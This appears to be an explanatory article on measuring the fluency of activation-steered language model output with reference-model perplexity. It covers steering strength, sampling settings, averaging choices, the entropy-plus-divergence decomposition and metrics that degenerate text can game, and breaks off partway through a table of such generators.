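# Reference-model likelihood as a test of whether steered text stays natural

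## Steering and the need to check the text it produces

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour without retraining it. While the model generates text, researchers alter its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) but not its weights (the parameters it learned in training). They have used steering to make models more honest, reduce toxic language and push conversation towards a chosen topic.

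Steering takes little compute, but it often damages the writing. A steered model may repeat itself, drift away from the question or stop making sense. Anyone who steers a model therefore has to check both that the intended change appeared and that the text still reads as natural language. A common way to check naturalness is to run the text through a reference model, often the same model with steering switched off, and measure how probable each piece of the text is under that model.

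### How a model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". A program then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so an odd choice early on can affect everything after it.

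Jurafsky and Martin explain that practitioners avoid always taking the most probable token because the resulting text is generic and often repetitive. Drawing tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, produces weird sentences, because the vocabulary has many unlikely tokens that are individually rare but together come up often. A usual compromise is to divide the scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is nearly the same as always taking the top token. Most people prefer text from somewhere between the extremes, so even without steering, the most probable text is usually not the text readers like best.

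### Adding a vector

A model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer passes on a long list of numbers, a vector, for every token. The simplest form of steering adds one fixed vector to these activations at one layer. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write it as

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation vector, $\mathbf{v}$ is the steering vector, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength, which sets how far the activations move.

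To find a vector for joy, the researchers have a model write 500 responses under an instruction to express joy. They collect 500 more that either express the opposite or start from an empty prompt. They run both sets through the model they want to steer, average the activations at the chosen layer for each set, and subtract the comparison average from the joyful one. The resulting vector points from the comparison text towards joyful text. The method relies on a widely held hypothesis that models represent concepts such as joy as directions in activation space, so that moving the activations along a direction makes the output express more of that concept.

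The step size is harder to choose because activations differ in size between layers and between model families, so a strength that has little effect at one layer can overwhelm the activations at another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore expresses $\alpha$ as a fraction of the activation's length and tries every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Without some such scaling, readers can infer little from $\alpha$ alone about how strongly a study steered its model.

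The target trait is the property that steering should add, restore or remove. Suppose it is a topic, the sea, and the prompt asks how to get a coffee stain out of a shirt. These invented replies show what might happen at three steering strengths.

| Steering strength | Invented reply |
|---|---|
| Low | Rinse the stain in cold water, rub in a little dish soap and wash the shirt as usual. |
| Middle | Rinse it in cold water straight away, as sailors rinse off salt spray, then rub in a little dish soap and wash. |
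| High | The sea, the salt of the sea, the waves and the sea, the sea, the sea, the sea |

At low strength the advice is sound and the sea is missing. At high strength there is plenty of sea and no advice.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain this pattern theoretically. In a simplified model, they prove that as the strength $\alpha$ increases, the probability of most tokens rises and then falls, while the probability of the few tokens most strongly linked to the concept keeps rising. Tokens unrelated to the concept peak at lower strengths than related ones. This suggests a "sweet spot", a range of strengths where words for the concept are likely but the probability is not yet concentrated on a few tokens. The peak occurs at a different strength in each context, so no single value of $\alpha$ suits every prompt.

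For real transformers, the architecture behind current language models, they prove that as $\alpha$ becomes very large, the next-token probabilities approach a distribution that depends only on the steering vector and not on the prompt. This happens because the added vector outweighs everything else. When they steered towards joy at a strength of 200, the ten most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". A model steered this strongly favours the same few words whatever the user asks. Sometimes the most likely token is a dash or a full stop instead, and then the output no longer expresses the concept either.

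Ordinary steering can make text much worse. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average coherence score of 49.3 under steering, against about 88 when researchers asked for the same behaviour in the prompt. The steered output was more often repetitive or irrelevant. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, tested three steering methods on models from two families. Wherever steering successfully introduced a concept into the text, fluency and adherence to the prompt dropped sharply. When they read the outputs, they traced at least part of the loss to repetition within single replies.

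*Steering at the Source* (2026) finds that coherence breaks down at lower strengths and more steeply when steering amplifies an extreme persona than when it pulls the model towards neutral behaviour.

### Why fluency needs its own measurement

A classifier that only checks for the sea would give the last row of the table the highest possible score. A measure of the target trait cannot catch this failure, because the text has too much of the trait.

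General capability tests are little better. Many steering studies use MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, as a guardrail, but as Macocco and colleagues point out, its format does not test how a model writes. *Steering at the Source* reports that the loss of coherence in its experiments did not track declines in knowledge or fluency, and that conventional benchmarks missed it. A text can be fluent from word to word and still be incoherent as a whole, so a measure of fluency may miss part of the damage.

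Researchers have been slow to add this check to their evaluations. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) assembled 17 datasets in *STEERINGSAFETY* to test what else changes when a model is steered for safety. They name reduced fluency as a known side effect of steering. Yet Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), who steer models towards honesty and compassion in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, object that the benchmark never assesses whether the steered text stays coherent. Several of the benchmark's tasks search the output for the right answer string, which doesn't measure the quality of the surrounding prose.

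The usual way to check steered text is with an LLM judge, a language model that follows written instructions to rate a text or pick the better of two. Macocco and colleagues use a judge with 32 billion parameters to give each reply separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for whether the concept is present, whether the text is fluent and whether it follows the prompt. Because the scores are separate, a high score for the concept can't hide badly degraded writing. Researchers can also change the criteria by rewriting the instructions.

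However, Macocco and colleagues consider such ratings reliable only when the judge is very large, and the number of texts to rate grows quickly. To plot how often a concept appeared, Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts, which makes 384 verdicts at each steering strength for a single layer, concept and model.

The ratings are also hard to interpret. A fluency score of 1 doesn't show whether the problem is grammar, repetition or something else, and the criterion itself can be ambiguous. When Macocco and colleagues rated a sample of replies themselves, they gave 176 of them a 1 for following the prompt where the judge had given a 2. Many were like the reply to "Explain a belief" that defined what a belief is, which the judge accepted as an answer and the human raters did not. Both readings are defensible, but a score that depends on which one is used is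 an unreliable target for tuning a steering method.

Hence the wish for a second signal, one that researchers can compute from the text without asking a judge for an opinion.

### Surprisal and perplexity

The probabilities a model uses to write text can also score existing text. A researcher feeds the steered text, meaning text generated while steering was active, into a reference model and looks up the probability that the reference model gives to each token, given the tokens before it. Surprisal turns that probability into a penalty, which is zero for a token the model predicts with certainty and grows as the probability shrinks. After "So long and thanks for", the word "all" has a low surprisal, and "refrigerator" would have a very high one.

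Perplexity summarises the surprisal of a whole text in one number. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model faces at each step, so lower perplexity means more predictable text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain it in their textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* using a language of three colour words. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text in that language. A model that gives "red" 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue", because it gives a high probability to four of the five words.

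The term "perplexity" comes from speech recognition. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that the IBM group, which Jelinek led from 1972, needed a measure of how hard a recognition task was. Competing teams in a US defence research programme quoted a "branching factor", an average of how many ways their grammar could continue at each point. Jelinek thought this was a false measure. In 1977 Jelinek and colleagues argued for perplexity with counterexamples. A task from Carnegie Mellon University had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and a branching factor of 35, while IBM's own Raleigh task had 250 words and a branching factor of about 7. The Carnegie Mellon task looked much harder by both measures, but it was slightly easier by perplexity, at 6.41 against 7.74 for the IBM task. Jelinek and colleagues conceded that perplexity also had weaknesses.

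Perplexity originally described how many choices a speech recogniser faced in a task, not the quality of the text. It could be calculated whether or not the sentences meant anything. The Raleigh grammar, for example, produced sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol".

Perplexity later became the standard way to compare language models. Each model is scored on the same text, so a lower perplexity means that the model predicts the text better. On 1.5 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, Jurafsky and Martin report a perplexity of 962 for a model that ignores context, 170 for one that uses the previous word and 109 for one that uses the previous two.

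Research on controlled text generation, which tries to give a model's output a chosen topic, style or attitude, reversed this arrangement by keeping the scoring model fixed and using it to evaluate the text. Macocco and colleagues describe perplexity as a frequent check in such work, based on the assumption that text stays fluent if it stays probable. They compute it with a separate model because steering may distort the steered model's own probabilities in unknown ways. Herbster and colleagues use the unsteered version of the same model.

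Taimeskhanov and colleagues also report a related measure, but they reverse the roles and use the steered model to score a million tokens of ordinary web text. This measures how much steering harms the model's ability to predict other people's writing, not the quality of the text it writes itself.

When we use newspaper text to rank models, we already know it is natural English. We don't know whether steered text is natural, and the only evidence we have is that another model could have predicted it. But some unnatural text is also easy to predict. In the last row of the table, once "the sea" has appeared four times, a fifth is a safe guess. So when does a high probability under a reference model show that steered text is natural?

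## How the score is computed

Researchers generate a response with steering on and save it. They then switch steering off and give the saved text to the reference model to score.

Steering usually runs through a hook, a short piece of code that changes the activations whenever the model computes the chosen layer. Removing the hook restores the original model exactly, so it can serve as the reference. To score a saved response, researchers record the probability that the reference model gives each token. They use teacher forcing, which means that each prediction is based on the preceding steered text, even where the reference model would have chosen a different token. Because the whole text already exists, a transformer can compute all these probabilities in one pass, so scoring a response takes far less time than generating it.

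The score is the average surprisal:

$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, c), \qquad \mathrm{PPL} = e^{H}$$

The response has $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the response tokens before it. The context $c$ is the text that comes before the response in the reference model's input, such as a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and the user's question. $H$ is the cross-entropy score, also called the negative log-likelihood per token. PPL is the perplexity, which some papers call "generative perplexity" when it is measured on generated text.

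Take an invented reply to the coffee-stain question from a model steered towards the sea, and suppose that each word is one token.

| Token | Probability under the reference model | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Rinse | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| it | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| with | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| seawater | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The surprisals add up to 4.61, and dividing by four gives a cross-entropy score of about 1.15 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The perplexity is $e^{1.15}$, or about 3.16, which is equivalent to choosing among about three equally likely options at each step. With base-2 logarithms, the score is about 1.66 bits and the perplexity is $2^{1.66}$, which is also about 3.16.

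"Seawater" accounts for half of the total. If its probability had been 0.0001 and the other three words had stayed the same, the score would have been 2.88 and the perplexity 17.8. In a short text, one improbable word can add more to the score than all the other words combined.

Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so the two carry the same information, but the same increase in cross-entropy adds more to perplexity when cross-entropy starts higher. An increase of 0.5 nats raises perplexity from 2.7 to 4.5 if cross-entropy starts at 1 nat, and from 55 to 90 if it starts at 4. Herbster and colleagues report cross-entropy because it is easier to interpret as steering strength rises.

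### Which model does the scoring

Steering has to be off during scoring. Suppose steering raised the probability of "seawater" from 0.1 to 0.7 and left the other three probabilities unchanged. The steered model would then give its own sentence a perplexity of 1.94, which looks better than 3.16 only because steering also changed the probabilities used to compute the score. A model draws its text from its own probabilities, so it will usually give that text a good score, however strange the text is.

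The simplest reference is the same model with the hook removed. Herbster and colleagues use this reference. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) also uses it, and steers a small Llama model to emphasise particular values, such as social justice or economic efficiency, when it answers questions about climate policy. This choice requires no second model, and generation and scoring use the same tokenizer. A change in the score between unsteered and steered responses then reflects what steering did to the text.

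When the unsteered model is the reference, text that shares its habits gets a better score. If the model is long-winded, long-winded text scores well. If steering is meant to remove a fault, text that still shows the fault gets a fairly high probability. The reference also changes with every model tested. Pan and colleagues therefore describe self-scored perplexity as a relative measure.

An external reference model avoids some of this. Macocco and colleagues used a single one, OLMo2-13B (an open model with 13 billion parameters), to score the output of every model and method in their comparison, including methods that retrain the model or only change the prompt.

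Diffusion language models start from masked or noisy text and fill it in over several rounds, so they do not readily give the probability of each token given only the tokens before it. Researchers therefore have little choice but to score the text with a separate model. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), which steers diffusion models, uses Qwen2-7B to compute perplexity. *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (2026), which guides them with small trained classifiers, uses GPT-2 Large.

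An external reference model also has biases, which may be unrelated to the model under test. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so it will give low probabilities to names and expressions that became common later. It is also a weak predictor by current standards and can give low probabilities to competent sentences. A larger or newer reference model will give the same texts different scores.

### What the reference model reads first

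The context $c$ can matter as much as the choice of model. Herbster and colleagues tested whether steering could restore honesty in a model whose system prompt told it to be dishonest. In one scenario, the model had missed a security flaw during a code review, and the person affected asked about the review. The honest and dishonest system prompts differed only in a closing instruction, which told the model either to report truthfully or to deflect.

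The steered model wrote its answer under the dishonest prompt. For scoring, the researchers replaced that prompt with the honest one, kept the user's question, and had the unsteered model compute the probabilities. The score therefore measures how predictable the answer is to the unsteered model when it is told to tell the truth.

Scoring under the dishonest prompt could have reversed the results. That prompt forbids frank admissions, so a successfully steered answer would have received a low likelihood and a smooth evasion a high one. Under the honest prompt, a grammatical, well-organised lie may score worse than a confession. This makes the score useful for checking whether steering brought the model back to its intended behaviour. But the score also mixes writing quality with the target trait, so a bad score may come from a well-written answer that is still evasive.

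Pan and colleagues, by contrast, gave their reference model only the response, without the question or the chat template, the set of markers that shows a chat model where each turn begins and ends. No instruction about values could then influence the score, so it is closer to a measure of the prose.

Scoring a response without its question gives the first few words too low a probability. "Rinse the stain in cold water" is a likely reply to a question about coffee on a shirt, but an unlikely way to begin a text. Later words that echo the question also become harder to predict. Chat models learn to answer within a chat template, so without it they may predict a response less well than they would in normal use.

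Leaving out the question also hides irrelevance. If a steered model answers the coffee-stain question with a well-written paragraph about tides, a reference model that isn't given the question may assign the paragraph an ordinary likelihood. With the question in the context, the first mention of tides would get a low probability. Even then the penalty fades, because once the response has changed the subject, each further sentence about tides is likely given the ones before it.

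*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) steers the sentiment of continuations to 1,000 opening passages. It measures fluency as the conditional negative log-likelihood under the same model, which is the surprisal of the continuation given the opening passage. *How to Guide Your Language Flow* has no prompt to include in the score because its models generate text without one.

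### Which tokens count

A researcher can score a whole response or only part of it. Herbster and colleagues allowed responses of up to 1,024 tokens but scored only the first 50, so that replies of different lengths would be comparable. This mattered because one of their steering methods lengthened compassionate replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strengths.

Length matters because prediction usually gets easier as a text goes on. The reference model has only the context when it predicts the first sentence, but by the tenth it can also use the topic, names and style of the earlier sentences. Longer responses therefore tend to have lower averages even if they are no better written. Macocco and colleagues name length and repetition as factors that can distort perplexity.

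A fixed window removes this effect but excludes all later text. A 50-token window covers two or three sentences, or about a twentieth of a 1,000-token reply. Suppose a response runs normally for 50 tokens at an average of 1.2 nats per token, then repeats one phrase for another 150 tokens at 0.1 nats each. The window gives a perplexity of 3.3 and leaves out the repetition. The whole response averages 0.375 nats per token, a perplexity of 1.5, so including the repetition makes the score look better. A researcher couldn't identify the breakdown from either score alone, though the second might look suspiciously low and prompt someone to read the text.

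Pan and colleagues cut responses at 1,024 tokens. Macocco and colleagues generated at most 100 tokens and found that the relative changes in their measures were negligible with 300. This check is worth copying because it shows whether a conclusion depends on the token limit.

A response that hits its length limit stops in mid-sentence and has no end-of-text token. If a response does finish, including that token in the average lets the score reflect whether the text stopped at an odd place. The extra token can affect the average for a 20-token response, though it has little effect over hundreds of tokens.

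### Averaging over many responses

The formula gives one number per response, but a study needs one number per steering strength. Suppose one response has 10 tokens with an average surprisal of 3 nats, and another has 90 tokens with an average of 1 nat. Three reasonable ways of combining the two responses give three different perplexities.

| Method | Calculation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all tokens | $e^{(10 \times 3 + 90 \times 1)/100}$ | 3.3 |
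| Average the two cross-entropies | $e^{(3+1)/2}$ | 7.4 |
| Average the two perplexities | $(e^3 + e^1)/2$ | 11.4 |

Pooling tokens across responses gives long responses more weight, which is risky when steering changes the length. Averaging the cross-entropies or perplexities of individual responses counts each response once, but because perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, a few very surprising responses can dominate the mean perplexity. If steering ruins one response in fifty, the mean perplexity may rise sharply while the median barely moves.

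The median perplexity describes a typical response. The mean is more useful to someone who plans to deploy the steered model, because it also reflects the one response in fifty with very high perplexity. Pan and colleagues report both for two versions of steering, a plain one and one that corrects for overlap between values. The corrected version had higher perplexity, by 0.12 in the mean and 0.19 in the median.

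### How the text was sampled

The settings used to sample text from a model affect the score even without steering. Besides temperature, many researchers set top-p, which limits sampling to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The reference model normally scores the text at temperature 1, without discarding any tokens.

The toy vocabulary from Jurafsky and Martin, whose four words have probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, shows the size of the effect. If an unsteered model draws the next word many times under different settings, and the same model scores the draws, the averages are as follows.

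| Sampling setting | Average surprisal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, nothing discarded | 1.21 | 3.36 |
| Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 | 1.02 | 2.76 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.6 | 0.94 | 2.56 |
| Always the most probable word | 0.81 | 2.26 |

The model and the prompt are the same in every row. The second row uses the settings of Herbster and colleagues, and the third uses those of Macocco and colleagues. Cautious sampling picks more of the words that the reference model also ranks highly, so the perplexity falls. A study that samples its steered text at a lower temperature than its unsteered text could therefore report that steering improved fluency when the improvement came from the temperature.

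### Why scores from different set-ups do not compare

The formula averages over tokens, and different models often divide the same text into different tokens, so two models can give a reply the same probability but different perplexities. In the example above, the four probabilities multiply to 0.01, the probability of the whole reply. Suppose another model splits "seawater" into "sea" and "water", with probabilities of 0.125 and 0.8. These multiply to 0.1, so the reply is as probable as before. But the formula now averages over five tokens instead of four, and the perplexity drops from 3.16 to 2.51.

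Dividing the total surprisal by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens would remove this difference. Two reference models would still not be interchangeable, because models trained on different text or to different standards give different probabilities to the same sentence. For scores to be comparable, the context, window, averaging and sampling would also have to match.

Published perplexities for unsteered text vary widely. Pan and colleagues report a mean of 2.27, while *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which also steers Llama models towards different human values, reports 13.98. The two studies use different references and texts, so this gap doesn't show that the second model writes six times worse. Steering raised perplexity to 16.05 in *VISPA*, and corrected steering raised it to 2.60 in Pan and colleagues' study. The first increase is about six times the second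 in absolute terms, but both are about 15 per cent. The percentages are a fairer comparison than the raw numbers, although they don't establish that the damage was equal, because the references and texts differ.

Perplexity cut-offs also may not transfer between set-ups. For most of its models, *Steering Without Breaking* accepts a steering strength only if the perplexity stays below 100. In the set-up of Pan and colleagues, almost anything would pass that limit.

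Studies also disagree about whether lower perplexity is always better. *How to Guide Your Language Flow* treats lower perplexity as higher quality, while *Steering Without Breaking* treats a value closer to the unsteered baseline as better. The second reading is safer for steered text, because a perplexity far below the baseline can be a symptom of repetition. It requires computing the same score on unsteered responses to the same prompts, as Herbster and colleagues also do. The prompts need to match because the score can change with the prompt set. Pan and colleagues found a median score of 2.55 for their corrected method on 50 questions and 2.48 on a larger set of 100, with the same steering and reference model.

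### Scoring human text with the steered model

Many steering studies report a perplexity that they compute the other way round, as in the million-token web test by Taimeskhanov and colleagues. The steered model scores text that people wrote:

$$H_{\text{human}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_{\text{steered}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ are the tokens of a web page, an encyclopedia article or a conversation. The formula has the same form as before, and papers tend to call both results "perplexity", but this calculation uses no text written by the steered model.

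In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), an early and influential example, Li, Patel and colleagues make a model more truthful by shifting the output of selected attention heads, the transformer components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. To help choose the steering strength, they measured the steered LLaMA-7B's cross-entropy on a sample of web pages from Open Web Text. Steering raised it from 2.16 to 2.48. They also computed the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering, which measures how far one probability distribution is from the other.

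Li and colleagues accurately describe both figures as measures of how far the model has moved from its original behaviour. Macocco and colleagues are less careful in a later paper, where they cite this study as an example of research that relies on perplexity to assess the side effects of steering on the quality of generated text, although Li and colleagues measured cross-entropy on text from web pages.

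A model's cross-entropy on web pages may have little to do with how its own answers read. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model for truthfulness instead of steering it, its cross-entropy on web pages fell to 2.10, slightly better than the untouched model's. They had alternated training on questions and answers with further training on Open Web Text, which probably explains the improvement, so the lower figure is no evidence that the answers read better.

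von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, went further and used this kind of score as a stand-in for fluency. They steered models towards concepts such as humour, creativity and truthfulness, and had each steered model score 128 high-quality samples from OASST1, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote. To rank steering set-ups, they divided the change in how often a concept appeared by the relative increase in perplexity on those samples. Their reason was that strong steering pushes activations far outside their usual range, until the model produces gibberish.

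At that extreme, the two kinds of score probably get worse together. At moderate steering strengths they can diverge, partly because a steered model scoring a human conversation predicts each token from sensible preceding text, even if it would have written something else. When the model generates text, each odd token becomes part of the context for the next one, so small errors can build on each other. Perplexity on human text could therefore rise only modestly while the model's own writing gets much worse.

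A steered model's perplexity can also rise sharply while its responses are still rated coherent. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, steered Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct away from making up false information. At one setting, the steered model's perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, rose from 4.81 to 48.17, but an LLM judge gave its responses at that setting an average coherence of 100 out of 100. The judge was lenient, since its average for the responses it rated below 90 was about 50, while a human rater's was 24. But the judge and the human largely agreed on which responses were better, and leniency alone is unlikely to explain a perfect average after a tenfold rise in perplexity.

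A likelier explanation is that Luikham generated the responses by always taking the most probable token. If steering lowers the probability of the right word from 0.9 to 0.3 but the word still ranks first, the output does not change, while the word's surprisal rises from 0.11 to 1.20. Each such drop in probability raises perplexity on human text. The steering vector also came from conversations about deception, and an encyclopedia article contains nothing relevant for it to act on.

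Two of the steering methods that Herbster and colleagues developed alter only tokens whose activations fall on the wrong side of a boundary, such as one between honest and dishonest text. If ordinary web pages seldom cross that boundary, such a method will barely change the perplexity on them, however much it changes the answers where it intervenes. The score on human text is still useful to anyone who plans to keep steering on for every request, because it can reveal damage to text that steering was never meant to affect.

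## What the score measures: entropy plus divergence

A steered model's cross-entropy score can fall because its text has moved closer to what the reference model would write or because the text has become less varied. The score adds these two effects together, but we can separate them with a little algebra.

Suppose that at some point in a reply the steered model gives token $v$ the probability $q(v)$, and the reference model gives it $p(v)$. The steered model picks the token, so $v$ comes up with probability $q(v)$, and its surprisal under the reference model is $-\log p(v)$. The average surprisal is therefore

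$$H(q,p) = -\sum_v q(v)\log p(v)$$

Since $\log p(v) = \log q(v) - \log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$, the sum splits into two parts:

$$H(q,p) = \underbrace{-\sum_v q(v)\log q(v)}_{H(q)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}$$

$H(q)$ is the steered model's entropy, the average surprisal of its own samples under its own probabilities. It is zero when the model always picks the same token. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The same identity holds for whole replies if $q$ and $p$ are distributions over entire texts.

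This example compares five possible steered models with a reference model that gives four words the probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. All results are in nats.

| Steered model's probabilities | Entropy | KL divergence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.43 | 1.82 |
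| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

A perfect copy of the reference model scores 0.94. A model that always outputs the first word scores 0.36, which looks much better even though the model has diverged from the reference. A model that always outputs the second word gets the worst score in the table, so a model that repeats one word scores well only if the reference model gives that word a high probability.

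The model in the second row is an equal mixture of the perfect copy and the model that always says the first word, and its score is midway between theirs. Franca and Tong (2026) prove in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* that, for any reference model, a generator that always writes the reference's most probable text gets the lowest, and so best, possible score. They also prove that mixing more of that generator into a perfect copy steadily lowers the score to that minimum.

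The identity also helps to interpret a matched baseline, the same score computed on unsteered replies. If the reference is the same model unsteered, reads the same context, and all sampling is at temperature 1, then the baseline is simply $H(p)$, and

$$H(q,p) - H(p) = \big[H(q) - H(p)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

KL divergence can't be negative, so a steered score below the baseline means that, apart from sampling error, entropy has fallen by more than the divergence. A score equal to the baseline could mean either that steering changed nothing or that a drop in entropy cancelled out the divergence.

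Low-temperature sampling makes the score harder to interpret this way, because a model sampled at temperature 0.6 no longer follows $p$ even without steering. In the textbook chapter's toy vocabulary, always choosing the most probable word removed all 1.21 nats of entropy and added 0.81 nats of divergence.

### Why perplexity on human text avoids the problem

Ordinary validation perplexity, the kind that researchers use to rank language models, splits in the same way. If $d$ is the distribution of human text and $m$ is the model under test, then

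$$H(d,m) = H(d) + \mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,m)$$

Every model scores the same human text, so $H(d)$ is the same for all of them. As Franca and Tong point out, a lower validation perplexity must then come from a smaller divergence.

The same split into entropy and divergence applies when a steered model scores human text. Steering did not change the entropy of the web pages in *Inference-Time Intervention*, so the whole 0.32-nat increase in the score is additional divergence from human web text.

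When the reference model scores steered text, the entropy term is the steered model's entropy, which can change with every steering strength. A lower score is guaranteed to mean a closer match only when it is calculated on fixed human text, because the entropy term is then constant.

### The direction of the divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric. Validation perplexity averages over human text, so it rises sharply whenever people write something to which the model assigns almost no probability. The score for steered text averages over what the steered model writes, so text it never writes contributes nothing.

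Suppose the steered model stops producing the fourth word in the example and redistributes its probability proportionally among the other three. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is only 0.11 nats. Entropy falls from 0.94 to 0.68, so the score improves from 0.94 to 0.79. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, is infinite because the reference model sometimes produces the fourth word and the steered model never does.

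If a steered model drops a share $s$ of the reference's probability and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged, its divergence is $-\log(1-s)$. For example, a model that drops half of the reference's replies, measured by probability, diverges by 0.69 nats per reply, or about 0.007 nats per token if replies average 100 tokens. This barely changes the score, even if the missing half includes every reply that disagrees with the user.

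Adding an improbable token raises the divergence far more than removing tokens does. Suppose the reference model gives "seawater" a probability of 0.0001 at some position, and the steered model produces it 30 per cent of the time but otherwise follows the reference. The divergence there is 2.15 nats, six times the 0.36 nats from removing tokens that hold 30 per cent of the reference's probability.

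Steering often targets a trait that the reference model rarely writes, but adding the trait need not cause a large divergence. Suppose the unsteered model mentions the sea in one reply in a thousand, and steering should make it do so every time. The smallest possible divergence is $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats per reply, which a steered model reaches by sampling only the replies that mention the sea, in their original proportions. Spread over 100 tokens, that is 0.07 nats per token. Steering usually won't reach this minimum, but a divergence far above it shows that steering changed more than whether the reply mentions the sea.

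### Comparing models at equal entropy

Researchers who build diffusion language models have run into the same problem, because they too score samples with a reference model, commonly GPT-2 Large. Many also report unigram entropy, which is the entropy of the token frequencies within a sample. A sample that repeats one token has a unigram entropy of zero.

*Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) argues that one pair of numbers per model is still not enough. Perplexity equals $e^{H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)}$, so if divergence stays the same, losing 0.1 nats of entropy cuts perplexity by about 10 per cent, and losing 0.5 nats cuts it by 39 per cent. Small differences in entropy can therefore determine how models rank. The paper compares three diffusion models of about 150 million parameters, MDLM, Duo and CANDI, and obtains contradictory rankings by varying each model's temperature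 between 0.875 and 1.

Pynadath and colleagues sample each model at many temperatures and plot perplexity against word-count entropy. They call the resulting curve a generative frontier and compare the models' curves at the same entropy. An interactive version of their article gives results for samples generated in 128 steps.

| Model | Word-count entropy, unmatched | Perplexity, unmatched | Perplexity at an entropy of 5.43 |
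|---|---|---|---|
| Duo | 4.83 | 27.4 | 57.3 |
| MDLM | 5.30 | 43.8 | 60.6 |
| CANDI | 5.25 | 44.8 | 67.0 |

Duo's perplexity is 37 per cent below MDLM's when entropy is not matched. At equal entropy the gap shrinks to 5 per cent, so most of Duo's apparent lead came from its less varied text.

Matching models on entropy works because the equal entropies cancel, leaving only the difference in divergence. Similarly, if two models have the same perplexity, the one with higher entropy is closer to the reference. If one model has both lower perplexity and lower entropy, we can't tell from the two points alone which is closer.

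Pynadath and colleagues measured a mean entropy of 5.43 on held-out pages from OpenWebText, the web collection on which the models trained. They also compared the models' entropy at a matched perplexity of about 17, roughly the level of natural text. There, CANDI had the highest entropy and ranked first instead of Duo. The frontier removes one arbitrary choice, but which model ranks first can still depend on where one compares the curves.

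*Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (Zekri, Uscidda et al., 2026) also considers perplexity and entropy together. One of its baseline models, UDLM, had low perplexity but noticeably lower entropy than the others, which the paper interprets as conservative writing with limited diversity. Consistent with this, 53 per cent of UDLM's two-word sequences were distinct, against 57 per cent for an ordinary autoregressive model, which writes one token after another. The paper also quotes a range of 5.60 to 5.70 for the entropy of natural OpenWebText, higher than the mean of 5.43 in *Generative Frontiers*, so a target entropy is best measured with the same procedure as the samples.

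### Good scores for meaningless text

Matching word-count entropy helps only if that entropy tracks the entropy term in the identity. Franca and Tong built four text generators to separate the two entropies. The generators need no training and don't use the scoring model. Each produces 1,024-token texts using only a list of common tokens or phrases from OpenWebText. For comparison, they also scored the output of twelve trained models and real OpenWebText, which had a perplexity of 17.1 and an entropy of 5.48.

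| Generator | How it writes | Perplexity | Word-count entropy | Trained models with worse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | Cycles through the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency | 19.6 | 5.93 | 11 of 12 |
| Mirror | Draws 512 tokens at random from the 5,000 most common, then repeats them | 40.8 | 5.20 | 7 of 12 |
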